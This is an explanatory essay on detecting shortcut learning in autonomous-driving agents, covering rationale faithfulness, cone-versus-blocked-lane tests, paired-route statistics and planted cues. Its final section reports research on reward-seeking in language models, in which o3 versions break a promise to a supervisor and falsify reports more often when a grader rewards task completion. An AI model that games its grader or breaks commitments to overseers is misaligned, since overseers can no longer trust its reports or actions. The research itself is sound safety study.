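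In a more drastic version of the test, from *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and colleagues gave four models rationales that recommended incompatible manoeuvres and also hid some of their inputs. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same whichever inputs they hid, and OpenREAD's stayed the same as long as it had the images. This shows that a model can ignore its text completely. But the test used only one scene, which is too little to conclude that Alpamayo-1.5 usually ignores its text, especially since the larger study found it the most responsive model to edited decisions.

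Chembu and colleagues also asked models to plan for a scene that differed from the images, for example one where a traffic light turned red. They compared the resulting paths with 209 reference paths that a language model had produced with planning tools and the researchers had checked for collisions. UniDrive-VLA was the most accurate planner in the original scenes, with an error of 0.68 metres, but its error rose to 2.90 metres under the changed conditions. WiseAD adapted best. Its error fell from 2.91 to 1.97 metres, and the researchers credit it with adjusting its plans in proportion to the change. However, it answered only 39% of the causal questions correctly, one of the lowest scores among the models.

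### Removing the object a model gives as its reason

Manalu and colleagues also changed the images and let the models write new reasoning. They used an image editor to erase objects that a model had named as its reason for a manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The new reasoning no longer mentioned the erased object as present or relevant, so the text does depend on the camera images. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same. The evidence for this mismatch comes from individual scenes, so it is unclear how common it is.

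They also checked, in unedited scenes, whether a model that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the problem because the test checks only whether the path ends to the left or right of where it began. If a car moves half a metre to the left within its lane while the road bends to the right, the path still ends on the right. Alpamayo's text often describes such small adjustments. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns at junctions, where a bend in the road matters much less.

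Taken together, the tests separate two things that a reader might expect of an explanation. AutoVLA usually announces the direction it will take, but editing the announcement hardly changes the path. One explanation is that the images and the driving instruction determine both:

images and instruction → stated reason

images and instruction → path

The text can then accurately predict the car's path without influencing it. Alpamayo-1.5's text does influence the path, but its statements that the car would go left or right poorly predicted where the car went.

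Ling and colleagues found that SimLingo does not need to generate text to drive well. In repeated runs on Bench2Drive, generating text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. The agent succeeded on 66.9% of routes with text at nearly every frame and on 69.6% with none. BLUE, which generated text in about a fifth of frames, reached 76.2%, so the text is useful at some moments. Those moments depend on the model, since the small network that chose them for SimLingo did not improve the success rate of another VLA, CriticVLA.

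### What an explanation says about a shortcut

Suppose a VLA approaches standard roadworks and writes "move left because the lane is blocked". This sounds like the intended rule, but an agent that reacts to cones could easily write the same. The VLA learned both its explanations and its paths from annotated recordings of driving in which blocked lanes and cones always appeared together.

The sentence should reassure us only to the extent that agents with the right rule would write it more often than agents that follow cones. If the former wrote it 95% of the time and the latter 90%, reading it would multiply the odds in favour of the right rule by 95/90, or about 1.06. Someone who had thought the two rules equally likely would now give the right one a probability of 51%.

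Plainly wrong explanations are much more informative than sensible ones. When SimLingo drove towards pedestrians and described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, the text showed that something had gone wrong, although not which cue caused the mistake. A sensible explanation can come from either a shortcut or the intended rule, especially in familiar scenes, where both lead to the same manoeuvre and the same words.

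## How can a shortcut be detected before deployment?

Testers can rarely tell from an agent's stated reasons whether it is following a shortcut or the intended rule, so they have to see what it does when the two call for different actions. Suppose a developer has trained a new agent in CARLA. It scores well on Bench2Drive, but someone suspects that it gets past roadworks by reacting to the traffic cones. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, since their results help to decide which of the more demanding ones are worth running.

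### Naming the proxy

A suspected shortcut should be described specifically enough that a test could show the description is wrong. "The agent makes a detour if and only if it sees cones" predicts that the agent will drive into roadworks that have no cones and swerve around cones that aren't in the way, whereas "the agent doesn't understand roadworks" is too vague to predict any particular error. Testers should look for both errors, because poor detection alone could explain the first and excessive caution alone could explain the second.

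The next step is to check whether the training recordings allowed the shortcut. A short program can count how many roadworks had cones and how often cones appeared without a blocked lane. If cones and blocked lanes always occur together, the training loss cannot favour the intended rule over the shortcut, though the agent may have learned it anyway. Many exceptions in the recordings make the shortcut less likely but don't rule it out. In two of the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed about 10% exceptions to avoid the shortcut. The count takes a few hours of work and no simulator time. It shows where to look for a failure under either kind of shift, but not whether the agent fails.

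### Removing or replacing the input

Before testing the agent further, the developer can check whether the usual benchmark could reveal the shortcut by training a copy of the agent that receives the positions of cones but no information about any other static object. If the copy passes the benchmark's standard roadworks scenarios, the original agent's success there is no evidence that it recognizes a blocked lane. Löwens and colleagues used the same reasoning when they replaced camera images with memories.

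As with other baselines deprived of some inputs, the copy's success does not prove that the original relies on cones, and its failure could mean only that the roadworks require another proxy, such as the warning sign.

This step requires at least one training run. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 in about six hours on two ordinary graphics cards, but a large camera-based agent takes much longer. The step tests the benchmark more than the agent. Still, scoring the copy both on recordings and in closed loop can show whether policy-induced shift makes the missing information matter. It cannot show the effect of scenario shift as long as the roadworks are the standard ones.

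### Editing a frozen scene

To test the agent itself, testers can pause the simulation as the agent approaches roadworks, change one thing, and compare the paths it plans before and after. Replacing the cones with barrels in the same positions keeps the same space blocked, whereas removing the cones also leaves fewer objects to detect. Moving the cones to the roadside tests whether the agent swerves unnecessarily. Removing something irrelevant, such as a litter bin, shows how much the path changes after any edit at all.

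If the agent's planned path changes when barrels replace the cones, but not when the bin disappears, the cones influence its plan in that scene. This influence is causal because nothing else in the scene changed, but the test does not show that the agent would crash.

An agent may rely on a cue even if removing that cue doesn't change its path. Suppose the agent makes a detour if it sees either cones or a warning sign. When both are present, removing only one changes nothing, so someone who tested each edit separately would wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither. Testers have to remove them together as well. Four suspected cues can be present or absent in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which is manageable in a frozen scene but laborious on full routes. The agent's reaction may also depend on distance, so testers should repeat the edits at several points along the approach.

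Each edit takes almost no time if the agent receives a list of objects. For a camera-based agent, testers have to render or retouch the images and make the LiDAR data match. Editing reveals sensitivity to scenario shift, one moment at a time. Testers can also imitate policy-induced shift by moving the agent's car, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did when they rotated it, but this covers only the positions that testers think to try.

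### Pushing the car off its path

Policy-induced shift is easier to study if testers start the agent in an unusual position and let it drive on. In the roadworks example, they could start the car halfway through the detour, a metre too close to the barrier, or in the oncoming lane with the cones already out of the camera's view.

If the agent returns to its lane when cones are visible, but stays in the oncoming lane when it starts from the same place without them, the cones probably guide its return as well as its detour. If it fails in both cases, it is bad at recovering, and there is no reason to think the cones are the cause. If it recovers every time, it can cope with the positions tested, though its own mistakes may lead it to positions that weren't tested.

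It's best to take the starting positions from the agent's own drives, because testers may otherwise reject an agent for failing in a position it would never reach. Each run needs only a few seconds of driving, so most of the work is in preparing the starts and deciding what counts as recovery. This step covers only policy-induced shift unless testers also alter the roadworks.

### Driving paired routes

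Only complete drives can show whether the reliance on cones affects the outcome. Testers build pairs of routes like those in *Fail2Drive*, one with standard roadworks and one with barrels instead of cones. In other pairs, the altered route has cones at the roadside but the lane is free. These tests combine the two kinds of shift, because the testers change the scenario and the agent's response then determines what it encounters next.

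If the agent hits the roadworks with barrels and also swerves around the harmless cones, the most plausible explanation is that it relies on cones. If it fails only at the barrels, the reason could be that barrels are harder to detect.

An agent's success is stronger evidence when it has been tested on more routes. If it passes all of 20 altered routes, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for routes of that kind is still 14%. If it passes all of 100, the limit is 3%.

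This step takes the most resources. Gerstenecker and colleagues needed about 131 kilometres of simulated driving per agent for *Fail2Drive*. Their software makes new pairs easier to build, because testers can reconfigure several existing CARLA scenarios without editing the scenario code.

### How certain is a drop?

Consider a hypothetical agent that drives 100 pairs of routes once each.

| | Passes the altered route | Fails the altered route |
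|---|---|---|
| Passes the familiar route | 58 | 22 |
| Fails the familiar route | 5 | 15 |

It passes 80 familiar routes and 63 altered ones, a drop of 17 percentage points. The 73 pairs with the same result on both routes contribute nothing to the drop. If n is the number of pairs, b the number in which the agent passes only the familiar route, and c the number in which it passes only the altered one, then

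drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With these numbers the standard error is √(27 − 2.89) / 100, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 7 to 27 points.

Someone who ignored the pairing would treat the results as two unrelated sets of 100 routes. The standard error would then be

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 100) = 0.063,

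and the interval would run from about 5 to 29 points. Pairing gives a narrower interval because some places are difficult with or without the alteration, and comparing each place with itself removes that source of variation. Without pairs, testers would need about 163 routes of each kind for the same precision.

In this example, both intervals exclude zero. If the agent had passed only the familiar route in 14 pairs instead of 22, the drop would be 9 points. The paired interval would run from about 1 to 17 points and the unpaired interval from −3 to 21, so ignoring the pairs could hide a real effect.

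If the agent drives every route three times, testers should average the three results for each route before comparing the routes in a pair. Counting the runs as 300 separate pairs would make the interval too narrow, at about 11 to 23 points, because the agent visited only 100 places.

The 17 points are also an average over every kind of alteration, so they don't show whether cones in particular cause failures. Perhaps only six of the pairs involve cones. If the agent passes the familiar route and fails the altered one in all six, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five pairs it would be 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. (The standard error formula is unsuitable for such small groups, since it gives zero when all six pairs agree.) Testers who search many kinds of alteration for the worst one will sometimes find a large drop by luck,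 so they should either suspect cones before the test or confirm the result on new routes.

### Would another training run give the same result?

The interval from 7 to 27 describes how one trained network would perform on similar routes, which is what a developer needs to know before deploying that network. Supporting a claim about the training method requires testing several networks, because networks that differ only in their random seed can rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

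PlanT 2.0's success rate on Bench2Drive averaged 83.8% across three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which gives an idea of the size of this variation. If the hypothetical agent's success rates on familiar and altered routes each varied by that much independently, the drop would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points between training runs, nearly as much as the 4.9 points from the choice of routes. With both sources included, the interval for the training method would run from about 4 to 30 points. Assuming independence probably overstates the variation in the drop, since a copy that drives better on familiar routes will often drive better on altered ones too.

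To reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs, the developer has to train more copies of the agent, not just test one copy on more routes. *Fail2Drive* varied only the evaluation seed, so its results can't show how much an agent's performance drop would change after retraining.

### Planting a cue to check the test

Any of these tests can miss a shortcut or suggest one that isn't there. Testers can't tell how often this happens with an ordinary agent, because nobody knows which shortcuts, if any, it learned. They can find out by planting a cue in the training data.

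Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, planted such a cue in CARLA, though to test a training method rather than a detector. They drew icons along the top of each camera image. A red circle imitated a brake light. An arrow showed the steering direction, and its thickness showed how much throttle the driver had applied a moment earlier. The icons had no effect on the car or the traffic.

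Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) made the recordings for *GABRIL* by having people drive ten Bench2Drive tasks 20 times each, 71 minutes in all. They picked the tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion and also tracked where the drivers looked. Gong and colleagues did not use the eye-tracking data. In their method, a vision-language model marks the objects that matter for each decision, and training penalizes the driving network for responding to other parts of the image. The table gives this method's driving scores, each from 20 drives, with their standard errors.

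| Routes | Original images | Images with icons |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 62.36 ± 3.89 | 44.73 ± 3.94 |
| New | 30.17 ± 2.83 | 26.76 ± 2.80 |

On the training routes, the icons lowered the score by 17.6 points, even though the method is meant to make the network ignore such things. On the new routes, the difference was 3.4 points, which is less than its standard error of about 4 (assuming the two scores are independent). The agent may still have responded to the icons there, since it was already driving badly and its score had less room to fall. Plain behaviour cloning did worse even without icons, scoring 47.83 on the training routes and 12.20 on the new ones.

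A larger experiment by Banayeeanzade and colleagues shows that a drop in score is a poor measure of reliance on a cue. They drew the previous action on the screen as an icon in 15 Atari games and trained eight copies of each agent. The average score of plain behaviour cloning fell in every game, by amounts ranging from 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road and mostly has to keep walking, so an agent that repeats its last action probably loses little. Changing only the icon in a frozen image would measure reliance more directly.

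Planting a cue makes a shortcut available, but the agent may not take it. To check a detector, testers therefore need agents whose rule they know. In the roadworks example, they could train 20 agents to make a detour whenever a blue barrel appears, whether or not the lane is blocked. They could train another 20 on ordinary detours, with barrels placed at random. Suppose the frozen-scene test flags 18 of the agents that follow barrels and 2 of the others. A flag is then nine times as likely for an agent with the shortcut as for one without it. If testers initially thought an agent had a 50% chance of having the shortcut, a flag would raise their estimate to 90%, and no flag would lower it to 10%. At six hours per agent, training 40 copies of PlanT 2.0 would take ten days on one machine.

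These error rates would be optimistic for natural shortcuts. The testers chose the barrel, so they know exactly what to edit.

### Cues nobody thought of, and the real road

Altering cues reveals only the shortcuts that testers think to check. Cones are easy to suspect because they are conspicuous and because PlanT 2.0 receives them as separate items in a list. A camera-based agent might instead respond to the colour of the road surface, or to a place in the town where roadworks often appear. If it passes 100 routes with altered cones, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often such changes cause failures, but they don't learn whether it relies on the road surface. When an agent fails for no known reason, testers can restore the scene to its familiar form one element at a time until the agent drives correctly, which may reveal a cue they hadn't considered.

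Fixing a shortcut can also make the test that revealed it less informative. Once a developer has trained the agent on roadworks with barrels, those routes are familiar, so success on them no longer shows that the agent can handle other obstacles. Developers should therefore keep some alterations out of training and save them for a final test.

The simulator is itself a stand-in for the road. It matches the road in many situations, but a developer who improves an agent until it passes every simulated test may be selecting for habits that work only in simulation. For example, simulated cones are clean and upright, and they reflect a laser the same way every time. Developers can repeat some of the steps outside the simulator, for instance by editing cones out of recorded images or setting up roadworks without cones on a closed track. Both methods have limits, because recorded images don't respond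 to the agent and the track has no ordinary traffic.

Roadworks have caused trouble on real roads too. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone in California on 5 November 2026. Waymo said its recent encounters with freeway construction zones had involved no injuries or collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated incidents of this kind when it barred the cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

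The department's public statement gives no technical cause for this incident, so it would be a mistake to use the CARLA results to explain it. An outdated map, a missed detection or a poor rule about closed lanes could each have sent the cars the same way. If cones marked the closure, PlanT 2.0 would be expected to make the opposite error, because it reacts to cones too readily. Finding the cause would require reconstructing the scene from the cars' data and changing one element at a time.

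### When a grader and its users want different things

Researchers have used the same design on language models. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and the suspected proxy is a high score from the grader. A model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims to do what its users want, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore created situations in which the grader rewards something different from what the users want.

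The researchers trained the model further on invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides, that describe what the grader rewards and what users prefer. In some of these, the grader rewards one way of building a list in Python, while users prefer another. The documents don't describe how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them, or might recognize a test and answer accordingly.

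Changing the model's belief about the grader alone would not be enough. If the model adopted the grader's favourite style, it might have inferred that users like that style too. In early trials, models trained to please one particular party changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The researchers therefore trained two copies with opposite beliefs. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

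gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Anything that raises both copies' use of f by the same amount cancels out, just as a difficult junction does when it appears on both routes in a pair.

To check the method, the researchers trained known preferences into models, much as a planted cue gives a driving agent a known shortcut. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps pointed to the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version rather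 than the measurement, since it had learned its role least well and the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the check was less clear-cut than intended.

They then applied the method to honesty in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

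| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance differences between attempts can't explain why the gap grew. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. But on some coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew only a little or showed no clear growth. All the versions also come from a single training run, and as with the hypothetical driving agent, more attempts would not show whether another run would turn out the same way.

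The usual fix may also be harder here than with cones. If a developer adds roadworks without cones to the training data, an agent that follows cones will make errors that training can correct. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores every situation. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns a high reward in all of them, so there are no errors through which training could penalize this strategy.
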